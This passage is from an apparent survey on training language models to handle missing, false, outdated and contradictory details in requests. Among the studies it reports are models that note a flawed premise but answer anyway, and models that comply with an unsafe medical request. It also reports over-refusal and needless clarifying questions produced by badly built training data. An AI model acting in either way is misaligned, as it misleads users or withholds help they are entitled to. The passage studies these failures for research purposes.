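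Newer work mostly agrees. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary counterparts and found that abstention lagged further behind answering in the reasoning models. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models on instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at a higher reasoning setting.

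### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

Researchers can check whether a reasoning model's written reasoning mentions a flaw in the question before the model answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt when they graded this reasoning along with the final answers than when they graded the answers alone. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning*, the models identified missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning. The same paper reports results for 83 people on a sample of the questions. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and they recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the reasoning models did.

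Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured how often a model identifies a defect in a problem but answers anyway. They gave 404 unanswerable problems to Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model. While reasoning, it identified the defect in nearly four out of five problems, but in 42.7% of those, or about a third of all the problems, it still gave an unsupported answer. The model failed on 53% of the problems overall, so most of its failures came after it had identified the defect, though in a substantial minority it had not identified it.

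### False premises, alone and inside a task

Models that don't write out their reasoning need a different test. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented models with the same false premise alone and inside a longer request. If a model corrects the premise when it stands alone, it must have the relevant knowledge, so ignorance can't explain a failure to correct it in the longer request.

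One study tested eight models on 300 false premises. One request asked about the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, but the car launched in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when it saw only this request, but described a public debut in 2008 when the user also said the text was for a literature review, asked for formal prose and told the model to keep to the outline.

All eight models corrected fewer false premises when the premises appeared inside a task. GPT-5.1's correction rate fell from 96.3% to 10.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. These figures don't show how likely a model is to correct a false premise in an ordinary task.

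Each premise was tested once on its own and up to ten times inside a task, with different wording each time. According to the paper's appendix, a premise counted as "suppressed" if the model fully accepted it in any of the trials inside a task. The published counts fit this rule. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 premises when they appeared on their own and accepted 259 of these at least once inside a task. The remaining 30 make up 10.0% of the original 300.

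With ten chances to fail, even a fairly reliable model can look poor. If a model accepts a false premise 4% of the time and each trial is independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did accept 4.0% of the premises in a separate experiment with one full task prompt per premise. Its reported suppression rate over up to ten trials was 31%, close to this estimate. Trials are not independent, because some premises are harder than others, but repetition can account for most of the difference.

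| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in a task, up to ten trials | Fully accepted in a task, one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 4.0% |

The counting rule also changes the ranking. GPT-5.1 has the lowest correction rate over repeated trials, but in a single trial it accepted only half as many false premises as DeepSeek-V3.2. The effect is still real, since GPT-5.1 fully accepted just 0.7% of the premises when they were presented alone. The repeated-trial figure is useful for testing whether some ordinary wording can make a model fail, but it greatly overstates how often a user would see a failure.

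The wording of the tasks also matters. Each task included a phrase discouraging extra comment, such as "no disclaimers needed" or "skip the intro". When Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the tasks separately, background about the user raised full acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A mild request to avoid extra material raised it by 10.1 points, and a length limit raised it by 8.9.

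Stronger wording had a larger effect. GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of false premises with only a 50-word limit, 61.0% when the user also discouraged checking the basics, and 90.0% when the user demanded plain facts without caveats. At that point the test measures whether a model will disobey an explicit instruction for the user's benefit. The model arguably should, because the user doesn't know the premise is false, but failing to do so is different from silently accepting an error in an ordinary request.

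### Evidence from inside the models

Chen and colleagues also checked whether Qwen3.5-9B's internal states, the numbers it computes for each piece of text, showed signs that it recognized false premises. They used 134 premises that the model had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a task. Its states at the false claim were almost identical in both settings, with a similarity above 0.99 out of 1. The model also rated the words of each claim about equally unlikely in both (a correlation of 0.96). The researchers concluded that it registered the error in both settings.

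This evidence is weak because the comparison included no true claims. A true sentence might also produce nearly identical states in two settings, and some sentences are less predictable than others whether or not they are true. Much of the task wording also came after the claim. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that follow a claim cannot change how the model represents it. The model corrected all 134 premises when they stood alone, which is better evidence of knowledge.

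Their other measurements suggest that the task begins to outweigh the false claim early in the model's processing. In early layers, the model drew on the claim only about 0.6 times as much when it appeared inside a task as when it appeared alone. In later layers, the model drew on it at least twice as much inside a task, but by then its internal states for correcting and complying had already diverged. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a similar pattern for unanswerable questions, in which components that favour answering act early and those that favour abstaining often act too late.

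Chen and colleagues then tried two ways to restore the corrections without retraining. The first, correction direction steering, averages the difference between the model's internal states in the two settings over 30 separate pairs of prompts and adds it to a middle layer as the model writes. The second, dynamic payload amplification, uses the shift in attention between layers to locate the false claim, then strengthens the claim's representation near the end.

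| Qwen3.5-9B on the 134 accepted premises | Corrected | Accuracy on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 77.6% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% |
| Correction direction steering | 58.2% | 61.0% |
| Dynamic payload amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% |

The starting rate is zero because the researchers selected premises that the model had failed to correct. Neither method supplied any facts, so the gains support the view that the model already had the knowledge. In a small trial, the learned direction restored 50% of corrections, while a random one restored 10%. But steering lowered the reasoning test score by about 17 points. The apparent improvement from amplification is doubtful, since the test had only 233 questions and excluded answers that exceeded the length limit. For Qwen, the correction rates also include replies that only expressed doubt. A later section covers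 training that targets premise correction directly.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, added the control that Chen and colleagues lacked. They compared answerable maths and coding prompts with closely matched impossible ones, such as a request for cot(−540°), which is undefined but which a model may give as 0. In 11 models, a single direction in the internal state separated the two kinds of prompt before the model wrote anything, with an average score of 0.939 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). Pretrained models already had this signal, so later training did not create it.

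Adding or subtracting this direction also changed whether some models treated a prompt as invalid, far more than random directions did. The direction was almost unrelated to the one linked to refusing harmful requests, which may explain why refusal training does not carry over to invalid prompts. But when Du and Hu applied their method to false premises, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, so a model that detects an impossible calculation may still miss a false premise.

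### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Asking a model directly is simpler than examining its internal states. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous.

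| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about ambiguous questions | The same with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

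GPT-4.1 recognised three-quarters of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost never asked for clarification. Su and Cardie concluded that the models detect the ambiguity but don't show it. They attribute this to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, although they did not test this explanation.

The false alarms weaken their conclusion. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, along with 52% of the questions that annotators had rewritten to remove an ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. If a model flags ambiguity everywhere, its flags don't identify which questions need clarification, and training it to act on them would produce many needless questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

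Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made most models ask for clarification even less often, although it raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%. A passage about the 1982 film gives the model an answer to "Who played Annie?" but doesn't show which film the user meant. The experiment may understate how often models ask in conversation, because they were told to answer the question directly.

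### When a familiar name hides a gap

Recognition can also fail because the model mistakes familiarity for knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people. By default, some internal features lead it to say that it can't answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that switch this default off. When the researchers activated those features for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

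The same thing can happen without interference if a model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Recognising the name switches off the default, and the model guesses. This differs from the failures Chen and colleagues studied because here the signal that should reveal a lack of knowledge is wrong.

### Choosing what to train

A developer can use these tests to sort a model's failures. In the invented example, the version that answers everything answered 90 defective requests as if nothing were wrong. The developer could show it those requests again, mixed with the 100 sound ones, and ask whether anything is missing, false or contradictory. Suppose it correctly names the defect in 60 of the 90 and raises a false alarm on 5 of the sound requests. It can then detect about two-thirds of the defects it ignored. If it raised false alarms on 60 of the sound requests, its success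 on the defective ones would be much weaker evidence of that ability.

The developer should train the model's response to the 60 defects the model can name. Li and Gu show that this can take very little training. They used a single problem about a payphone call, which gives the price per minute after the sixteenth minute but not before. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-4B to abstain from unanswerable questions, then used ten training updates to move the model, which did not have the instruction, towards the copy's behaviour.

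After training, the rate at which the model answered despite having named a defect fell from 42.7% to 4.5%, and abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 47% to 86%. However, accuracy on answerable problems fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal states distinguished sound from unanswerable problems equally well before and after training, so the training appears to have changed the model's response without changing its ability to detect defects.

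The model needs training to detect the other 30 defects. Li and Gu's method depends on the instructed copy detecting the defect. When they instead trained on two difficult problems that even that copy did not readily label unanswerable, overall accuracy barely changed (from 66.9% before training to an average of 67.5% after).

The defect determines what detection training must supply. Training on pairs of requests that differ only in whether they include a weight can teach a model to notice when the weight is missing. To catch an outdated claim, the model also needs the current fact, from training or a search.

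## Building training examples with missing, false, outdated and contradictory details

Real users send plenty of defective requests, but a developer who collects them often cannot tell what a user left out or which answer would have been right. Researchers therefore usually start with a question whose answer they know and damage it on purpose:

1. Choose a clear question with a known answer.
2. Remove or blur a detail, insert a false or outdated claim, or add a contradiction.
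3. Record each change in a checklist of points that the model must ask about or correct.
4. Write the response that the model should give, or generate it with another model.
5. Keep the original question as a control, so that the model also practises answering.
6. Check that the altered question really has the intended defect and still reads naturally.

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) points out that nobody has systematically updated popular question sets such as Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, so answers taken from them may be out of date.

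### One question through every alteration

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces and major cities to 34, and Bình Dương province became part of Ho Chi Minh City. Addresses now give the ward, the smallest unit, followed by the province or city. Suppose a developer starts with a question about posting a parcel to Bình Dương.

| Version | Request | Checklist | Target response |
|---|---|---|---|
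| Original (control) | "It's August 2026. I'm posting a parcel to an old address in Bình Dương, Vietnam. Which province or city do I write on it now?" | None | "Ho Chi Minh City." |
| Missing detail | "It's August 2026. I'm posting a parcel to an old address in Vietnam. Which province or city do I write on it now?" | The province in the old address | "Which province is in the old address?" |
| False claim | The original, plus "I know Bình Dương became part of Đồng Nai last year." | Bình Dương did not join Đồng Nai | "Ho Chi Minh City. Bình Dương became part of it last year, not of Đồng Nai." |
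| Outdated premise | "It's August 2026. I'm posting a parcel to Bình Dương province, Vietnam. Does the province go before or after the ward?" | Bình Dương was a province only until 30 June 2025 | "After the ward, but write Ho Chi Minh City. Bình Dương stopped being a province in July 2025." |
| Contradiction | "My friend's old address is in Bình Dương according to her email, but in Hà Giang according to her card. Which province or city do I write now?" | The two provinces conflict | "Which one is right? For Bình Dương, write Ho Chi Minh City. For Hà Giang, write Tuyên Quang." |
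| Unknown to the model | The original, which this model almost never gets right | None, because the gap is in the model's knowledge | "I don't know which province or city covers that area now. Vietnam's statistics office publishes a conversion table." |

The false claim fits into the original question, so the reference answer stays the same. The outdated premise needs a new question and answer, because someone who believes Bình Dương is still a province would have no reason to ask the original question. A second control could ask about Lai Châu, a province the reform did not change, to test whether the model has learned to announce a change whenever it sees a Vietnamese address.

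### AskBench

Zhao and colleagues automated most of this procedure to build AskBench, a set of 800 test conversations. They drew on Math500 (competition maths), MedQA (medical exams), GPQA-d (graduate-level science) and BBH (difficult reasoning puzzles). Each source supplied 100 questions with missing details and 100 with false claims.

To create questions with missing details, a language model was told that it was an expert in "query obfuscation" and asked to remove or blur critical information while changing nothing else. It returned the altered question, a summary of what it had removed and a checklist. To create questions with false claims, it was asked to keep every fact in the original and add confident wrong statements. The record listed each wrong statement, the correct fact and why the statement misleads. Because the original facts are still there, a model can ignore the false claim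 and reach the right answer without telling the user about the mistake, so the checklist is needed to catch that omission.

One original question is how metformin, a diabetes drug, mainly works. In the altered version, the user claims that it stimulates insulin secretion and asks why, in that case, it rarely causes low blood sugar. The checklist has one item, the false claim about insulin. In the model conversation, the assistant corrects the claim, asks whether the user meant metformin, and then explains that the drug reduces glucose production in the liver and improves insulin sensitivity. One weakness of the example is that the altered version is a different question but keeps the original reference answer. Another is that the assistant didn't need to check which drug the user meant, since the user had named it three times.

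Zhao and colleagues discarded a question if the language model repeatedly failed to return its output in the required format. This filter checks only the format, so a well-formatted question with no real defect would pass. They therefore audited 50 questions of each kind on five criteria.

| Result of the audit | Missing details | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, coherent wording | 98% | 100% |
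| Checklist covers every decisive point | 90% | 98% |
| Checklist items are clear and verifiable | 88% | 98% |
| Failed at least three of the five criteria | 4% | 2% |
| Average number of checklist items | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The first three rows count questions with minor flaws as passes. Results for missing details were weaker because some removed details weren't strictly decisive and some checklist items were worded too broadly. With only 50 questions, the true share of incomplete checklists could plausibly be from 4% to 21%.

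The audit also covered the test questions. The training questions came from two other sources, DAPO (maths problems) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). To balance easy and hard questions, Zhao and colleagues sampled attempts at each one and grouped the questions by how often the attempts succeeded. They then altered the questions in the same way. Next, language models wrote both sides of a conversation, using separate prompts for the opening question, for points still missing from the checklist and for the final answer. If that answer was wrong, the researchers used another prompt to get a new explanation that ended in the reference answer.

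In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details more systematically. They split very detailed image descriptions into separate details, each with an importance weight and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?" They then hid a varying number of details, more often the important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. Varying the number keeps an assistant from learning to ask a fixed number of questions.

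### Making sure a false premise is false

False claims need more care when they concern facts about the world. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the MisFactQA dataset from verified statements in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*. They split each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, then replaced the object with a wrong one of the same type. For example, David Trimble won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1998, but one altered question asks why he received it in 1999. The target response corrects the year and explains that he won for his part in the Northern Ireland peace process.

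Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each example, and two people then checked the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues kept only the examples on which both people agreed, which left 540 for training and 600 for testing. This is much stricter than auditing 100 questions, but also much harder to scale.

Replacing one name with another doesn't always make a claim false. *MultiHoax* (2025) warns that the new claim may be merely unverifiable, and that the question can sound odd. The prompt for *NeoQA* (2025), a set of questions about invented news events, requires exactly one false premise that cannot be true if the source text is true. The generating model must also return the sentence that the premise contradicts, so a reviewer can compare the two.

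Some false premises become true over time. Chen and colleagues reviewed each of their 300 premises by hand to confirm that it contained a verifiable falsehood. One premise, in a request to compare Gemini 4.5 and GPT-6.5, is that both models exist. It is false only until Google and OpenAI release models with those names.

### Outdated premises

To build an outdated premise, a developer needs the old fact, the new fact and the date of the change. Official reforms supply all three. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used conversion tables from a Vietnamese reform and fixed templates to produce 7,995 test items. Where the answer changed, it generally stored the old one too, so that outdated answers can be told apart from ordinary errors. Places that the reform didn't change serve as controls.

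Their results suggest that questions should also specify the date they refer to. At least 20 of the 67 models they tested had learned about the reform, but 14 of those gave only the new province for at most 11% of undated questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%. A training example without a date may therefore penalise a model for a reasonable reading of the question.

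Documents can also be outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with an old document and a current one in the same format. A single old document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. For 50 reversals, they also showed models the same old document at two dates, one while it was valid and one afterwards, to catch models that simply distrust old documents. The models barely responded to the dates alone, but when the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Training examples could start with explicit expiry dates, then include cases that give only the dates.

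*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds 400 scenarios from changes in a user's life. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, breaking a leg. The user later asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, giving their daily riding as the reason. A judge model filtered out scenarios that made the change too obvious, and human experts reviewed the rest.

All three are test sets, and training data for outdated premises are much scarcer. The closest examples teach a model to update its answers. *SearchInstruct* (2025) pairs an outdated answer, marked as rejected, with a minimally edited current one. *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension* (2026) does something similar for software questions, and adds questions whose answers haven't changed so that the model doesn't unlearn them. The user doesn't assume the old fact in either case, so the model gets no practice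 at correcting outdated premises. A developer could adapt such pairs by writing the old answer into the question as a premise.

The right target response also depends on the model's training cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) judges whether a fact has changed relative to each model's cutoff. If Bình Dương's merger came after the cutoff, the target response in the table would require the model to state something it had never learned. Gekhman and colleagues found earlier that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches models to fabricate. The developer should supply a document with the new fact or write a target that says the boundaries may have changed.

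### Contradictions

The simplest contradiction is within a single request. For example, Wang and colleagues state in one question that Trimble won the prize in 1998, then ask why he won it in 1999. They also tested models on sound, contradictory and false-premise questions built from the same facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 75% of the sound questions correctly, 45% of the contradictory ones and 15% of those with a false premise. Contradictions are probably easier because both dates are in the text, whereas a model can check a false premise only against its memory. Training on contradictions may therefore do little to help models handle false premises.

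A developer can create a pair of contradictory documents by copying one and editing the copy. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) changes a central name, number, date or place throughout the document instead of just adding "not", then has a different model confirm that the edited text supports the new answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) calls for the fewest exact replacements that will produce a plausible wrong answer, including changes to any other figures that depend on the changed one. Otherwise the document may contradict itself and reveal the edit.

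When real sources conflict, the right response depends on the type of conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a set of real search results that people labelled by type of conflict. A search for when Toyota "first came" turns up 1933, 1937 and 1955, and each may be right for a different meaning of the question. The model should explain the dates or ask which one the user wants. If one source is outdated, it should use the newer one, and if experts disagree, it should report the disagreement. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same categories, along with one for misinformation.

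Training data with contradictory details are also scarce. MisFactQA includes contradictory questions in its training set, but collections of conflicting documents, such as ConflictBench in *ConflictScore* (2026), mostly serve as tests.

### Finding out what a model does not know

To find questions that a particular model doesn't know the answer to, a developer has to test the model, because editing a sound question can't produce them. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, did this with 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models for each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, with some randomness in the answers. To check how stable the results were, they retested Gemma-4-12B on about 5,000 facts.

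| Label | Right answers out of eight | Same label when tested again |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 6 to 8 | 93.3% |
| Weak | 2 to 5 | 59.6% |
| Unknown | 0 or 1 | 98.9% |

The middle label is unstable because eight attempts give only a rough estimate. If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly each time, the chance of at most one right answer in eight is

0.8⁸ + 8 × 0.2 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 50%

so such a fact is about equally likely to count as unknown or weak. The known facts can become training examples with their normal answers, and the unknown ones can become examples of "I don't know". Leaving out the weak facts avoids the least reliable labels, though it also removes practice on borderline cases.

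Other researchers use different thresholds. Pan and colleagues describe labelling a question "I don't know" only if every attempt to answer it fails. *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (2025) lets the developer choose how many attempts must succeed for a question to avoid that label. Requiring more successes produces more "I don't know" examples and so, presumably, a more cautious model.

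Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but one attempt is often enough to identify facts a model doesn't know. When a single answer was wrong, the label based on eight attempts was "unknown" 91 to 97% of the time. Most of these deliberately obscure facts were unknown to the model, so the figure would be lower for common knowledge. Aijaz and colleagues estimated that using extra attempts only where the first one suggested some knowledge would cut the time for Gemma-4-12B from 39 to 7 hours on an eight-GPU machine.

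The grading and the prompt also affect the labels. In a pilot with 200 facts, the number graded as known to a model in English rose from 6 to 30 once the grader accepted alternative names. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that offering "Unknown" as an option can lead models to decline questions they can answer. Labels made with such a prompt would teach the model to repeat this mistake.

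Even accurate labels of what a model knows become outdated when the model changes. In Arabic, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma knew 6.5% of the facts and the 31-billion-parameter version knew 12.9%, so training the larger model on the smaller one's labels would teach it to decline questions it can answer. Letting the smaller model reason first also raised its share to 9.0%. One model's list of unknown facts is still a useful starting point for another, since 76 to 99% of the facts on it were also unknown to models from other families. Lists of known facts overlapped much less.

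Training can also make labels out of date. *KARL* (2026) therefore estimates what the model knows from its attempts during reinforcement learning, instead of using a fixed list. *REIN* (2026) does the same and counts a question as within reach if at least one attempt succeeds. *REIN* acknowledges that the result depends on the number of attempts and the sampling settings, so repeated failures don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

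### How altered questions go wrong

**The question may still have an answer.** Suppose the contradictory sources in the parcel example named Bình Dương and Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. Both provinces are now part of Ho Chi Minh City, so the conflict would not affect the answer. Some of Chao and colleagues' scenarios have a similar problem. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot. This is supposed to show that the user has moved away, but it could equally happen on holiday.

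An altered question can still be answerable if capable models that see only that version keep arriving at the original answer. For multiple-choice questions, they must do so more often than they would by guessing. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a second model to search for reasons why a supposedly impossible task could be done. If such examples stay in the training set, the trained model learns to decline or question valid requests. This may have happened with some of the maths problems that Shi and colleagues rewrote.

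**A model may detect the defect from the wording alone.** If "I know that" appears only before false claims, a model can learn to contradict confident users without checking any facts. Questions with details removed also tend to be shorter and vaguer than the originals. Du and Hu standardized punctuation and capitalization in FalseQA, a set of questions with true and false premises, and found one question under both labels. Phan and Nguyen excluded 779 items from their main comparisons because the question already contained the new ward's name, so a model could copy the answer.

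If a simple classifier can separate altered questions from originals by length, punctuation or stock phrases, the model probably can too. Another sign that the model relies on these clues is that it does well on new questions from the same generator but misses defects in requests written by people. Adding confident true claims to some controls removes the most obvious clue.

**A checklist may include irrelevant details.** One AskBench checklist, for a question about a boy with a swollen abdomen, has six items, including his exact age, where he comes from and how many weeks into the pregnancy he was born. Another item, on the protein and total calories in his diet, suggests the answer is a form of malnutrition, which a doctor could probably recognise without all the other details. A model that must cover every item will learn to ask users for details it doesn't need. To test an item, the developer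 can fill in two different values and remove the item if the correct answer stays the same. Weighting items by importance, as Pranav M R and colleagues do, could help in principle, but in their experiments weighted and unweighted scores were almost identical.

**A training set may contain too few sound questions.** Training only on defective requests gives a model no incentive to answer directly. Zhao and colleagues used only altered questions in reinforcement learning, and the model they trained on missing details answered 62.5% of clear requests directly in another test, down from 100%. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking premises badly also worsens performance on ordinary questions.

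The best controls differ from the defective version in only one respect. FalseQA pairs each of its 2,365 false-premise questions with a corrected version, and Wang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of both. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents, which can act through software tools. Each pair has one sound task and one with a single defect. An agent passes only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the defective one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* has a *p*(1 − *p*) chance of passing, which is at most 25%.

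Controls also need checking, because a flawed one teaches the model to answer when it should not. Liu and colleagues ran the sound version in every pair from start to finish to confirm that it could be completed. Three people then reviewed 100 pairs and judged 94 to 98% of them well designed.

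## The simpler methods: instructions, example responses and preference pairs

The easiest way to change how a model handles defective requests is to tell it what to do in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning on example responses takes more work because it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Preference training usually takes even more work, since it needs at least two responses to each request and a way of deciding which is better.

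### Instructions

An early prompting method showed that a plain instruction to ask may not be enough. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous copy of each, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They gave both kinds to a version of GPT-3. Telling it to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous barely helped, so they split the job into separate prompts:

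1. The model read five labelled examples and judged whether the new question was ambiguous.
2. If it was, the model completed a sentence announcing a clarifying question.
3. A simulated user replied, and the model answered the original question.

A right answer earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the model had first asked an unnecessary question. GPT-3 scored 34 out of 100 by default, 38 with the plain instruction, 48 when it always asked and 54 with CLAM. These were easy cases, because "she" obviously refers to nobody. But GPT-3 could evidently detect the ambiguity and didn't act on it until a separate step made it do so.

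Newer models still follow instructions to be cautious only some of the time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, with the correct option removed from half of the questions. The study first asked the models to choose the best option or abstain if none was appropriate, then repeated the test with an added rule that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

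They also used 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 191 requests that physicians designed to draw out unsafe advice. For these, the cautious prompt told the model to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty instead of speculating.

| Failure rate without → with the cautious prompt | US exam questions with no right option | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
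|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The prompt helped every model on every test, usually with little downside. Accuracy on the intact exam questions fell by an average of one percentage point for four of the models, and by more for Grok 3, which the prompt helped most. On HealthBench questions that contained enough information, the models asked for more or referred the user elsewhere about 3.5% of the time with either prompt.

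Many failures remained. In one adversarial request, a five-year-old had the classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts. The exam figures may overstate the problem, though, because asking for the "best" option encourages a model to pick the least bad one.

The HealthBench results also provide little evidence about whether instructions can get models to ask clarifying questions. Without the cautious prompt, the models answered without seeking clarification an average of 81% of the time when a request lacked details but showed no sign of danger. The cautious prompt never told them to ask, and an instruction to do so might have worked better.

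Instructions can also reduce one error while increasing another. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested whether three models could tell when a missing entry means "no" and when it means "unknown". For example, you can tell who was not invited from a complete guest list, but not from half of one. When prompted to abstain, the models drew fewer unwarranted "no" conclusions but also replied "unknown" more often when the record was complete.

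### Example responses

Supervised fine-tuning can build the behaviour into the model, so that it no longer depends on a prompt. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then trained the model on the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't.

After this training, three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters expressed doubt about 87 to 97% of the false-premise questions in FalseQA, compared with 2 to 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that doubted every question would score even higher, so a more demanding test is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On this test, the largest model scored 69 out of 100 on a set of exam questions, compared with 52 after ordinary fine-tuning. On simple facts like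 those it had trained on, the gain was less than half a point.

A single attempt at a question is a crude test of whether a model knows the answer. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option exam question is right a quarter of the time, and when it is, R-Tuning would train it to say "I am sure".

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were right. They then trained the model to answer known questions with one of its own right answers, and all others with a fixed sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

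The trained model gave wrong answers to only 6% of the test questions, but it refused another 19% that it could answer by the researchers' standard. It could answer only 45% of the questions to begin with, so it was refusing about two in five of those. Labels from other models made this worse. With labels based on which questions Baichuan2-7B could answer, Llama's share of right answers fell from 29% to 9%.

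Cheng and colleagues also concluded that a stricter definition of "known" makes a model more truthful. The comparison is unfair because more questions count as unknown under a stricter definition, and refusing to answer any of them counts as correct.

In *The Art of Saying No*, Brahman and colleagues (2024) went beyond missing knowledge with CoCoNot, a collection that includes incomplete requests, false premises, questions nobody can answer and unsafe requests. They found that fine-tuning an assistant directly on example refusals could cause over-refusal and weaken its general abilities. Low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones, gave a better balance between appropriate refusal and general ability.

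A fixed refusal sentence is easy for a program to detect, but a parent who reads it won't learn that the child's weight is missing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work which found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses that accompanied unfamiliar questions in training. A model will therefore tend to repeat the refusal sentence if those responses were all that sentence, and to state specific facts if they were specific facts, whether or not it has learned the correct ones.

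### Correct answers that teach fabrication

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the question of whether a store-brand syrup contains sorbitol, with the answer "Yes" copied from the label. The answer is true, but the model had no evidence for it. Besides the fact itself, the model may learn to answer such questions confidently without evidence.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each training question 170 times with varying prompts and called the fact unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

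The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Performance on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and had become worse at recalling what it knew before. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known test facts fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% after 50 passes.

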